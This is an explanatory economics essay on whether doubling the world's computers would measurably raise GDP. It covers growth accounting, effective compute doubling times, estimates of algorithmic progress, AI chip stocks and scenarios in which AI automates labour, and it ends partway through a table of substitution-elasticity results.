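# Would Doubling the World's Computers Show Up in GDP? Effective Compute, Growth Accounting and the Automation of Labour

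## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

The claim is that one more doubling of the world's computers would have no visible effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. It comes from the observation that the world's supply of computing power, or compute, has grown much faster than its GDP. Katja Grace (2016), writing for the research group AI Impacts, cites a rate of 61 percent a year for general-purpose computers between 1986 and 2007, which amounts to more than fourteen doublings in 21 years. Economic growth did not speed up to match. The claim matters because some researchers expect artificial intelligence to multiply growth rates, and decades of ordinary growth alongside ever more computers look like evidence against that prediction.

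In June 2024, the podcast host Rob Wiblin put that objection to Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work). Wiblin asked why growth had been flat or declining for fifty years if information technology was leading up to an economic transformation. Shulman answered that doubling the number of people in a place at least doubles output, once the stock of buildings and tools has had time to catch up, while doubling the number of computers has no comparable effect. He gave the example of Japan, which has few natural resources per person but is rich because it has many people and advanced technology.

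His main reason is that computers have so far done only a small share of the economy's tasks. They overtook people early at arithmetic, and the job of "human computer", a person who did sums for a living, disappeared. The world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as those people did, but that arithmetic isn't worth billions of times their wages, because extra sums add little value when the other inputs to production stay fixed. Adding people, by contrast, increases every kind of work at once.

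Shulman also argued that computers have added little computation compared with human brains. By his estimate, an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, performs about as much computation as one human brain. Ten million new H100s a year would therefore add about an eighth of one percent to the computation of eight billion human brains. Earlier computers were closer to ant brains, so there was little reason to expect that doubling their number would double the economy.

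These explanations differ in what would remove the obstacle. If it is quantity, further doublings will be enough, but if it is that computers can do few jobs, more of the same machines will not help until the software improves. The argument from quantity also relies on a rough comparison between chips and brains, and Shulman added that software had been using computation less efficiently than brains do. The argument from tasks is stronger because it does not need that comparison.

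### Why workers are different

The idea that twice the people can produce twice the output assumes that production can be copied. If one town has a bakery, a school and a power station, a second town with as many people and machines can build the same. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, gives this as the reason doubling every input should double output. It adds the economist Paul Romer's insight that ideas are not used up. The second town can use the first town's designs without depriving it of them. If people in the second town think of something new, both towns gain, which is why Shulman adds "or more".

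The phrase "after capital adjusts" matters because it means that buildings and tools double along with the workers in Shulman's comparison, whereas the computers double alone. A like-for-like comparison would hold everything else fixed in both cases. With a standard production function in which labour has a weight of 0.6, twice the workers with the same tools would produce about 50 percent more rather than 100 percent, so the contrast would be smaller but still large.

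Economists had made related arguments well before the current wave of AI. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article, *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (1998), reported that some analysts thought the computer sector was too small a share of GDP to have a large economic effect.

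Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, turned the point about tasks into a model. In his model, doing any one job well makes the others more valuable, and either a person or a machine can do each job. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and Hanson wrote that they are then "mostly irrelevant to growth". Growth becomes much faster once they do most jobs.

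Shortened to one sentence, this reasoning becomes the claim that doubling the world's computers would not show up in GDP figures. That version leaves out the reason, which is the small range of tasks, and raises a question about measurement that neither Hanson's model nor Shulman's contrast depends on.

### The accounting terms

Nominal GDP adds up what buyers pay at current prices. Real GDP corrects for price changes, so it rises only when an economy produces more or better things. Nominal and real growth are fairly close for most goods but far apart for computing. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives three very different estimates of AI growth, depending on what is measured. US spending on AI compute grew by over 140 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025. Raw computing capacity grew by over 200 percent a year, because chips improved and each dollar bought more capacity.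 AI output corrected for quality grew by over 2,000 percent a year, because better algorithms also got more out of each calculation. Effective compute is the measure that counts the gains from both chips and algorithms.

Even after adjusting prices correctly, statisticians must decide how much weight to give each product in the total. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, an online essay, points out that if they value past output at recent prices, goods that have since become cheap count for almost nothing. A smooth curve of real GDP then describes real estate better than electronics. A comment under the essay notes that the US statistical agency stopped relying on a single base year in the 1990s, partly because computer prices had fallen. It now chains the years together, in effect using every year as a base. This removes the worst of the distortion, but each product is still weighted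 by what people spend on it at the time, so computing can improve enormously while its weight stays small.

A stock of machines is also different from the yearly flow of purchases. Suppose a country owns 100 servers, buys 30 a year and scraps 10. If it doubles its purchases for one year, it ends the year with 150 servers instead of 120, which is only 25% more. The claim is about the stock, meaning all the computers in use and the work they do.

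Buying a computer and using it affect GDP in different ways. When an American firm buys a server from abroad, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it again as an import, so US GDP barely moves. The server's work counts later, when someone sells the resulting services to a final user or uses them to produce something else. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that yearly revenue from fully used AI data centres would be of the same order of magnitude as the spending on building them. That estimate assumes that a large share of AI services goes straight to final users, which the paper describes as reasonable while other firms are still early in adopting AI.

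An input's income share is the fraction of total income that goes to pay for its use. In rich economies, labour receives roughly 60 percent and computing about 1 percent. An input's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Under competition, the two numbers are equal. Suppose 1 percent more computers would raise output by 0.01 percent. Firms will pay what the extra computers add, which is 0.01 percent of output. All computers of the same kind cost the same to use, so the whole stock, which is a hundred times as large, earns 1 percent of output. Economists can therefore use payments to estimate the effect of computers on output, which they cannot observe directly. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that firms pay for computers what computers add.

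Growth also has a part that no measured input explains, called total factor productivity, or TFP. Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity*, a teaching case, explains that economists measure it indirectly because nobody can add up millions of small improvements in how firms work. They subtract the contributions of labour, capital and the other measurable causes from growth and attribute the remainder to technology. The remainder also includes measurement errors. If a firm reorganises itself around its computers and gains more than the computers cost, the extra gain shows up in TFP, and computing's share of income does not reflect it.

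### What "invisible" can mean

GDP might show no sign of a doubling because the doubling really adds little to production, which is the reading Shulman's argument supports. The best early estimate of computers' contribution came from Stephen Oliner (1994), who calculated that computer hardware added 0.16 percentage points a year to US output growth between 1970 and 1992. His baseline assumed that computers earn the same return as other capital and that official procedures measure their output correctly. He went on to examine both assumptions, along with the decision to count only hardware.

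Alternatively, the gain could be large but missing from the statistics. The World Economic Forum's *Why are digital technologies missing from economic statistics?* (2016) describes a dispute about this. The economist Robert Gordon argues that digital technology cannot match electricity or indoor plumbing in importance, while technological optimists reply that nobody is counting its contribution. The optimists are making two separate complaints.

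One complaint is that statisticians fail to measure things that GDP is supposed to include. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* makes this complaint about services, whose output is hard to count. It argues that if computers help service firms about as much as they help manufacturers, official figures understate the growth of services. The conclusion depends on that premise, which is a conjecture.

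The other complaint is that people benefit from things that GDP was never meant to include. In Quartz's *MIT's Erik Brynjolfsson is redesigning GDP for the 21st century*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson observes that free products, such as Wikipedia articles, add nothing to GDP. Information goods made up about 4.6 percent of the US economy in the early 1980s and the same share when he spoke, although people had far more information by then. He did not conclude that GDP was wrong. GDP measures production for sale, so free benefits fall outside it. Even with perfect statistics, a large unpriced benefit can have little effect on GDP.

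Statisticians might also record the gain without anyone being able to pick it out, because GDP rises and falls for many reasons. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, reports that US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year through the 2010s, roughly half the pace from 1995 to 2004, and then swung up and down during the Covid pandemic. He thinks that swing was probably mostly an artefact of which people were working and how intensively firms used their capacity. If a doubling of computers raised output by half a percent over two years, the gain would be substantial and would be included in the data, but no one looking at the curve could tell it from such disturbances. Persistent changes are also hard to spot. Cato Institute's *Understanding Growth Slowdown* notes that shifts in the long-run growth rate often become apparent only years afterwards.

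Better price indexes would reveal a gain that statisticians had missed, and a longer run of data or a comparison between similar firms might reveal one hidden by noise. Neither would make a small gain larger. A gain can be mismeasured, hidden by noise and small all at once, and a flat GDP curve alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

### One doubling and a run of doublings

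A single doubling raises the level of output once, after which growth returns to its old rate, but doubling every year raises output every year, and the gains compound. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) states that computing has strongly falling returns, so each additional machine adds less than the one before, but that exponential growth in computing can offset this and sustain its contribution to economic growth.

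In Hanson's example, ordinary computers have a 2 percent share of output, their price halves every two years, and the world economy grows at 4.3 percent a year. If computer prices stay constant instead, his formula gives growth of about 2.9 percent. Computers can make this much difference despite their small share because their price falls so quickly. Hanson credits them with about 40 percent of technological progress in the example, which fits poorly with his description of them as mostly irrelevant to growth.

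The American computer-making industry is a similar case. According to the Kansas City article, the computer sector grew by an average of over 26 percent a year from 1982 to 1996, ten times the rate of the whole economy. Issues in Science and Technology reports that computer producers made up less than 3 percent of private GDP in the 1980s but accounted for a third of the economy's TFP growth. The analysts who inferred a small effect from the sector's small share had therefore left out how fast it was growing. Steady economic growth also does not prove that the past doublings did nothing, since growth might have been lower without them.

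### A claim about the present economy

The argument holds only while computers do few of the economy's tasks. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, human labour has always complemented machines, so adding more machines eventually leads to a shortage of people to work with them. AI and robots that could replace nearly all skilled labour would remove that shortage. Shulman explained the mechanism to Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a year before the Wiblin interview. He said that if an AI can stand in for a worker, twice as many computers can run two of them, and the two can do different jobs. Computers would then behave like the workers in his contrast. He puts the economic return to each doubling of compute at a modest fraction so far, but expects it to rise as computers do a wider range of tasks.

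With the same parameters, Hanson's model gives 4.3 percent growth with ordinary computers and 45 percent once machines can substitute for people. The 45 percent figure is best taken as an illustration, because in the model new machines appear instantly and never wear out. But the direction of the result does not depend on those details. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed several strands of the theoretical literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate.

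This weakens Wiblin's objection considerably. While computers do only a few jobs, growth should look ordinary whether AI will eventually replace most labour or never come close, so ordinary growth is poor evidence for either view. The range of tasks computers can take over and the income from each further doubling of compute are better evidence.

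## What is effective compute, and how fast is it doubling?

Effective compute is the money spent on computing, multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much more each operation achieves than it did in a chosen starting year. The product of the first two is physical compute, the total number of operations. A company that wants twice as much work from its AI systems can spend twice as much on computing, wait for chips that perform twice as many operations per dollar, or find a method that gets the same result from half as many operations.

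Suppose a firm spends $1 million on computing one year and $2 million the next. In that time, chips improve so that a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, and software improves so that the same results take a third of the operations. The firm's spending has doubled, its physical compute has tripled, and its effective compute has grown ninefold.

Extra spending draws electricity, workers and factory space away from other uses. A better algorithm takes work to discover, but afterwards anyone who knows it can run it on existing machines. Effective compute can therefore double without any new computers. The claim about doubling the world's computers concerns only physical compute, whereas models of automation such as GATE, built by the research organisation Epoch AI, use effective compute as the input that lets machines take over tasks.

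### How doubling times combine

Because the three factors multiply, their percentage growth rates don't add up to the total, but the logarithms of their growth factors do. If spending grows by a factor g₁ each year, operations per dollar by g₂ and algorithmic efficiency by g₃, then effective compute grows by g = g₁ × g₂ × g₃, and ln g = ln g₁ + ln g₂ + ln g₃. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles in T = ln 2 / ln g years. Writing each logarithm as ln 2 / T and dividing through by ln 2 gives

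1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃

where T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the doubling times of spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Since 1/T is the number of doublings per year, the formula means only that doublings from separate sources add up.

If spending doubles every 12 months, operations per dollar every 24 months, and algorithmic efficiency every 8 months, then effective compute doubles every 4 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 + 1/8 = 1/4. Multiplying the yearly growth factors gives the same result, since 2 × 1.41 × 2.83 is about 8, or three doublings a year. Adding the yearly percentage increases instead (100, 41 and 183) would give growth of 324 percent rather than the correct 700 percent.

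The combined doubling time is always shorter than the shortest of the three, and a slow component hardly affects it. In this example, effective compute would double every 4.8 months instead of every 4 if chips stopped improving, and every 8 months if algorithms stopped improving.

### Measuring American AI from its electricity use

Companies publish little about how much AI computing they do, so Korinek and McKelvey estimated it for the United States from projections of data centres' electricity use. Chip specifications told them how much power each type of chip draws and how many operations it performs per second, and Epoch AI's records of large clusters gave them the mix of chips in service. From these figures they calculated how many hours each type of chip ran. They multiplied the hours by the chip's speed to get physical compute, and by an hourly rental rate to get spending. Many companies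 own their chips, so part of this spending is what they would have paid to rent them.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute, $ billion | 37 | 90 | 219 | 9.3 months |
| Physical compute, million H100-equivalents | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 | 7.3 months |
| Quality-adjusted AI output, 2023 = 1 | 1 | 24 | 567 | 2.6 months |

The doubling times here come from applying the formula to Korinek and McKelvey's growth rates. The measure in their paper closest to effective compute is quality-adjusted output, which grew by about 2,270 percent in 2025.

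Dividing spending by physical compute gives the price of computing. An H100-equivalent cost about $34,000 a year to use in 2023 and about $20,500 in 2025, so a dollar bought roughly 29 percent more computing each year. At that rate, operations per dollar double every 33 months.

That is slower than the improvement Epoch AI finds in new chips. Epoch divided the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The two estimates should differ somewhat, because Korinek and McKelvey measure all the chips in use, many of them bought earlier. They also hold the rental rate of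 each type of chip constant, so their price of computing falls only when newer chips make up more of the total.

To convert physical compute into quality-adjusted output, Korinek and McKelvey estimated how much more each calculation achieves as software improves. They did this separately for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. For inference they used prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The data list the lowest price in each performance tier. A new top tier enters the price index only in the month after it appears, so the launch of a better, more expensive model isn't counted as a price change.

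Within the tiers, the price of a token, which is roughly a fragment of a word, fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens as it had the year before. But models' answers to the same benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as many answers as it had the year before (35 divided by 2.2).

For training, they relied on a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two thirds each year, so each operation achieves about three times as much as it did a year before.

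Together, these imply that inference output grew about 39-fold a year and training output nearly ninefold. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their compute between the two, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split and average the two figures to get total growth of about 24-fold a year. The choice of split has a limited effect on the doubling time, which would be 3.8 months if all the compute went to training and 2.3 months if it all went to inference.

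Growth in spending accounts for about 28 percent of the doublings in quality-adjusted output, and cheaper operations for about 8 percent. The other 64 percent comes from the quality adjustment, which on its own has a doubling time of about 4.1 months. This fits with *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey's policy brief on the same estimates, which calls algorithmic progress the largest of the three forces.

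That 64 percent includes more than algorithmic progress, though. Prices also fall when sellers accept lower margins, so the method works only if margins stayed about the same. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that AI companies earn positive but modest margins on inference, which they consider consistent with stable margins. They also acknowledge that counting operations leaves out improvements in a chip's memory and in the connections between chips. If those improvements made inference cheaper, the calculation attributes the savings to algorithms.

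They checked the electricity method against a second estimate, based on worldwide chip sales. They report that the two agree once they allow for the difference between the United States and the world, and call this an informal validation. The growth rates are closer for 2025 than for 2024. By the sales method, worldwide spending grew by 166 percent in 2025, compared with the 142 percent they found for the United States. In 2024 it grew by 291 percent, twice the American figure.

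### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than estimates of spending or chips. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3× a year, which means it doubles every seven or eight months. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published a higher estimate of about 6× a year, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. The same month, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16× to 60× a year.

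Suppose physical compute grows 3.1-fold a year, as it did in the United States. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, effective compute doubles every 3.7 months. If they improve 6-fold a year, it doubles every 2.8 months, and if they improve 60-fold, every 1.6 months.

Much of the disagreement comes from which measure of performance each group holds fixed. The 2024 study compared models by how well they predict text, while the December 2025 estimates compare them by their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Developers can raise these scores a great deal after a model has learned to predict text, for instance by training it further on problems with known answers. That further training may leave the model no better at predicting text, in which case only the estimates based on test scores will include the gain.

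How much compute a developer can save also depends on whether it is catching up or going first. A developer trying to match last year's best model knows that it can be done and often has a good idea how. It can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which takes much less compute than reaching the same level unaided. The MIRI estimate is about catching up in this sense. These savings are available to anyone who wants last year's abilities, but a developer trying to build the most capable model yet has no stronger model to copy.

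If a developer spends more on choosing and cleaning its training data and then needs less compute, one researcher may call that algorithmic progress while another treats data as a separate input. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones, so the estimated rate of progress depends on the size of the models compared.

Suitable data is also scarce. Developers have increased compute and changed their methods at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of a model's improvement came from each. Many no longer disclose how much compute they used. An interval from 1 to 50 is reasonable given how little we can learn from such records.

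For today's best models, a factor of 3 a year is probably too low, because it leaves out most of what developers do after the first stage of training. The higher MIRI figures measure how quickly the cost of a given ability falls, so using a factor of 60 to forecast what next year's most capable model will be able to do would be a mistake.

### How many AI chips are there?

Korinek and McKelvey's figures stop at 2025 and cover one country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database has worldwide figures, drawn from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It covers the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second at its peak. These operations use low-precision numbers, which are enough for most AI work. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100,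 so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database was released. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the total at 17.1 million by early 2026. It also reports growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which means the total doubles every seven months.

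Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on Epoch's work, reports that it grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. At that rate it doubles every 8.7 months.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT, but it has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. The total stock of computing power is the sum of all past sales, so it kept growing faster than sales for a while, but its growth has now slowed to nearly the same rate. Epoch sees signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

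This rate for sales, a doubling every nine months, has become the usual figure for AI computing, but people sometimes apply it to the wrong quantity. Epoch's figure is for computing power, and the number of chips grows more slowly because each new chip does more. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that data centres hold about 20 million AI chips and that the number itself should double roughly every nine months, to reach 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice what Korinek and McKelvey estimate for the whole United States in 2023.

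The largest AI developers are expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count. None of these rates applies to the world's total compute, since a company can grow by taking a larger share of the chips.

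Epoch's figures also imply less American compute than Korinek and McKelvey's do, though the comparison is rough. If the world's stock tripled to 17 million H100-equivalents over 2025, it averaged a little over 10 million during the year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which would make the American average about 7.5 million. Korinek and McKelvey's figure is 10.7 million. Epoch's own confidence intervals mostly run to about 1.5 times the central estimate in either direction, so a gap of 40 percent is not alarming, but it does mean that the level of American compute is less certain than its growth.

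With the world's stock of AI chips growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would double about every four months.

### What the measure leaves out

Effective compute is defined only relative to a particular test. If a new model passes a school exam with a sixteenth of the computation an older one needed, the same chips can process sixteen times as many exams in the same time. The new model may be no more efficient at another task, and there may be tasks that neither model can do, however much compute it uses. Epoch AI has found that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level and the test.

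So doubling effective compute does not mean doubling useful work. Korinek and McKelvey likewise caution that their own figures depend on benchmark scores, which have an uncertain connection to economic value. They add that people use powerful models for simple tasks and for tasks of little benefit.

Training and inference also benefit from different improvements. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, excluding growth in physical compute, inference efficiency rose about 12-fold a year and training efficiency a little under threefold. Developers can trade one against the other by training a small model for longer than usual, which makes it cost more to produce but less to run. A single number for algorithmic progress doesn't capture this trade-off. Inference efficiency matters more for AI's day-to-day work in the economy, while training efficiency has more to do with what the next models will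 be able to do.

Even the measure of physical compute depends on the job. Epoch has built an index of how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works as an agent on a long, many-step task. Epoch assumes the system already holds 262,000 tokens in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, so memory and the links between chips matter as much as raw speed. On this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak operations grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200. However, Epoch calculates the index from chip specifications, and when it tested the GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3, the chip reached about half the calculated rate. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next platform improves on the GB300 by a factor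 of only about 2.2.

Epoch counts chips that designers have delivered, including some not yet installed, and does not subtract retired chips. Retirements make little difference because sales are growing so fast that most of the stock is less than two years old.

A larger omission from Epoch's database is every other kind of computer, including phones, laptops, games consoles and ordinary servers. Their total computing power has probably grown more slowly. Grace's figure of 61 percent a year for general-purpose computers up to 2007 means a doubling every seventeen or eighteen months, about half the recent pace of AI chips. If AI chips did half of the world's calculation and grew 2.6-fold a year, while everything else grew by 60 percent, the total would double in about eleven months.

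The algorithmic gains don't apply to these machines either, except where they run AI. A method that reduces the compute needed to train a language model doesn't speed up a payroll system or a supermarket till. Most of what computers have contributed to the economy so far has come from such software, and its effective compute grows little faster than the hardware it runs on.

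## How much would GDP rise if the stock of computers doubled once?

Doubling the computers that run AI would raise US GDP by about 0.5 percent, and doubling the country's entire stock of computers would raise it by 1 to 1.4 percent. Both figures come from growth accounting, which estimates how much an input adds to output from what firms pay for it.

### The growth-accounting equation

Suppose that an economy's output Y depends on its labour L, its computers C, its other capital K and its technology A, so that Y = A × F(L, K, C). For small changes, output growth is then

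ΔY/Y = ε_L × ΔL/L + ε_K × ΔK/K + ε_C × ΔC/C + ΔA/A

where each ε is an output elasticity. Competitive firms keep renting computers until the last one adds just as much as it costs, so the rental price r equals the marginal product ∂Y/∂C. (Both are in units of output.) That makes the elasticity of computers

ε_C = (∂Y/∂C) × C/Y = rC/Y = s_C

which is the share of income that goes to computers. The same reasoning applies to labour and other capital, so

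output growth = s_L × labour growth + s_K × growth of other capital + s_C × computer growth + TFP growth.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, used a version of this equation with computer hardware as a separate input. They assumed perfect competition and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, so the shares add up to one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official American growth accounts, also assumes constant returns and that better technology raises output by the same percentage whatever the mix of inputs.

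For a change as large as a doubling, the equation has to use logarithms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics multiplies an input's share by the change in the natural logarithm of the input's quantity, which for a doubling is ln 2, or about 0.69. A doubling is about seventy successive increases of 1 percent, each of which raises output by about s_C times 1 percent if the share stays constant. The gain from one doubling is therefore about 0.69 times the income share.

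Most firms own their computers, so statisticians must estimate what the firms would have paid to rent them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the rental price covers a return on the money tied up in an asset and the asset's loss of value, with an adjustment for taxes. If the owner of a $10,000 server needs a 10 percent return and the server loses 30 percent of its value in a year, the rental price is $4,000. A building of the same value might rent for $1,200. Computers therefore account for a larger share of income than their share of the capital stock suggests.

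### When payments misstate the gain

Firms with market power hold back output to keep prices up. They stop renting computers while the next one would still add output worth more than its rent, so the income share understates the elasticity. If prices are 20 percent above marginal cost, a share of 0.7 percent means an elasticity of about 0.84 percent.

Market power can also make the measured share too high. Official accounts usually treat whatever is left after wages as income from capital, and some of that may be monopoly profit. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues warn in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that such profits among AI suppliers can push up measured capital shares. Estimates based on market rents for chips avoid this problem, because a firm deciding whether to use another chip compares the chip's output with the full rent, including Nvidia's profit margin.

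Spillovers make the income share an underestimate, because a firm pays only for the benefits it receives itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that in 2024 the research capital that firms owned added 0.3 percentage points to growth in output per hour, and that spillovers from research, which appear in TFP, added another 0.3 points. If computers had spillovers on that scale, doubling their stock would raise GDP by twice as much as the income share implies.

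Adjustment costs reduce the gain, because installing new machines takes up staff who would otherwise be producing something to sell. Byrne and colleagues explain that the correct weight for each type of capital is its income share minus the elasticity of these costs. Nobody has reliable estimates of that elasticity for separate types of capital, so they used income shares alone. The total weight on capital is still correct, but some types may get too much of it and others too little. AI chips probably get too much, because firms are installing them so fast.

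These errors could plausibly halve or double the estimate. It would rise from half a percent to 5 percent only if the spillovers from computers were about nine times as large as the benefits to the firms that use them.

### Productivity gains and Hulten's theorem

An economy can also get more from its computers by using them better. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that if an industry becomes 1 percent more productive, the economy's output rises by 1 percent times the industry's sales divided by GDP. An industry with sales of $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy has a weight of 1 percent, so if it becomes 10 percent more productive, GDP rises by 0.1 percent, or $30 billion. This is the amount the industry would save by producing the same output with fewer inputs.

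The weight is based on sales because a more productive industry saves on everything it uses, including materials bought from other industries. For the same reason, the industries' weights add up to more than one. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, call the theorem foundational for growth accounting because it gives the first-order effect on the whole economy without requiring knowledge of its full structure. Competitive firms have already chosen the cheapest way to produce, so rearranging production after a small change gains them almost nothing more.

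Suppose a better algorithm doubles what every AI chip can do. For users, this is the same as having twice as many chips, so the gain in GDP is again 0.69 times the share of income that AI compute earns. The formula therefore works for effective compute as well as physical compute, provided the algorithm helps with the work people pay for.

Hulten's result holds for small changes. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019) extended it to large ones, where the industry's weight changes along the way. If x is the change in the logarithm of productivity and λ is the weight, the logarithm of output changes by approximately

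λx + ½ × (dλ/dx) × x²

When cheaper computing leads buyers to spend a larger share of their income on it, the second term is positive and later improvements have a larger effect. The effect of later improvements shrinks if buyers spend a smaller share. According to Bontadini and colleagues, Filippucci and colleagues (2024) added such corrections to their estimates of AI's effect on productivity and found most of them small compared with the first-order effect. But those estimates were for gains of a fraction of a percent a year, so they are weak evidence about what happens after many doublings.

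### The American figures

Korinek and McKelvey put the rental value of US AI compute at $219 billion in 2025. That is 0.73 percent of an economy of about $30 trillion, so one doubling would add 0.5 percent to GDP, or about $150 billion a year. The second set of chips would add less than the $219 billion the existing chips earn because each further chip goes to a less valuable use.

The share is uncertain. If Epoch AI's lower count of American chips is right, the share falls to about 0.5 percent, and a doubling would raise GDP by about 0.35 percent. The $219 billion also includes about $12 billion for electricity, so doubling the chips without adding power would raise GDP slightly less.

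This is the gain if the stock of other capital stays the same. Over several years that stock would grow, because a richer economy invests more and extra computers make other investment more profitable. Bontadini and colleagues use the standard long-run formula, which divides the initial gain by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60 percent, the 0.5 percent gain becomes about 0.8 percent.

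The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not give an income share for all computers in its annual release, but its growth figures allow a rough calculation. In 2024, businesses' information-processing equipment grew by 4.6 percent and added 0.3 percentage points to the growth of capital, so it must have earned about 6.5 percent of capital income. Capital received about 40 percent of all income in the business sector, judging by how the bureau combines the growth of capital and labour. Multiplying these shares puts the equipment's income at about 2.6 percent of business output, or between 2 and 3 percent allowing for rounding.

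Information-processing equipment also includes telephone networks, medical scanners and photocopiers. Growth rates from the 1990s give a rough idea of computers' share of the total. Between 1990 and 2000, computers grew by 28.6 percent a year, communication equipment by 7.9 percent, the remaining equipment by 3.5 percent and the whole group by 13.6 percent. To produce that average, computers must have had a weight of between 28 and 40 percent. If the split is still similar, computers now earn 0.7 to 1 percent of business output.

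That figure probably leaves out most of the AI build-out. In 2024 the bureau's measure of computers grew by only 5 percent, while Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI compute tripled. That alone should have raised the total by 20 percent or more. Adding the AI share to the official share gives about 1.5 percent for all computers, so doubling them would add about 1 percent to GDP. With a generous share of 2 percent, it would add 1.4 percent.

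The answer depends more on whether "computers" includes software than on any of these refinements. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that software, including the research that goes into it, earned 6.9 percent of US business output between 2017 and 2024. Running the same programs on twice as many machines does not double the stock of software. If software and hardware both doubled, output would rise by about 6 percent.

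AI compute earns a smaller share of GDP worldwide than in the United States, where it is concentrated. Epoch AI puts the American share of AI compute at 72 percent. If the $219 billion that American AI compute earns is the same share of the world total, the world's AI compute earns about $300 billion a year. That is about a quarter of one percent of world GDP, which is roughly $115 trillion, and doubling the compute would add a little under 0.2 percent to GDP. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI chips in 2025 at about $180 billion, which is of similar size, although it measures chip sales rather than the rent on all the chips in use.

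### Many doublings, and losing the computers

The calculation so far holds computers' income share constant. To find out how much that matters, economists use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If s is computers' share today and the number of computers is multiplied by m while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

[s × m^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s]^(σ/(σ−1))

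When σ is 1, the formula becomes m^s, and computers' share never changes. When σ is infinite, computers and the other inputs are interchangeable, and the formula becomes s × m + 1 − s. The results below assume that computers' share is 1 percent today.

| Elasticity of substitution | One doubling | Ten doublings | Computers cut to a hundredth | Computers' income share after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
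| 0.5 | +0.5% | +1% | −50% | 0.001% |
| 1 | +0.7% | +7% | −4.5% | 1% |
| 2 | +0.8% | +72% | −1.8% | 24% |
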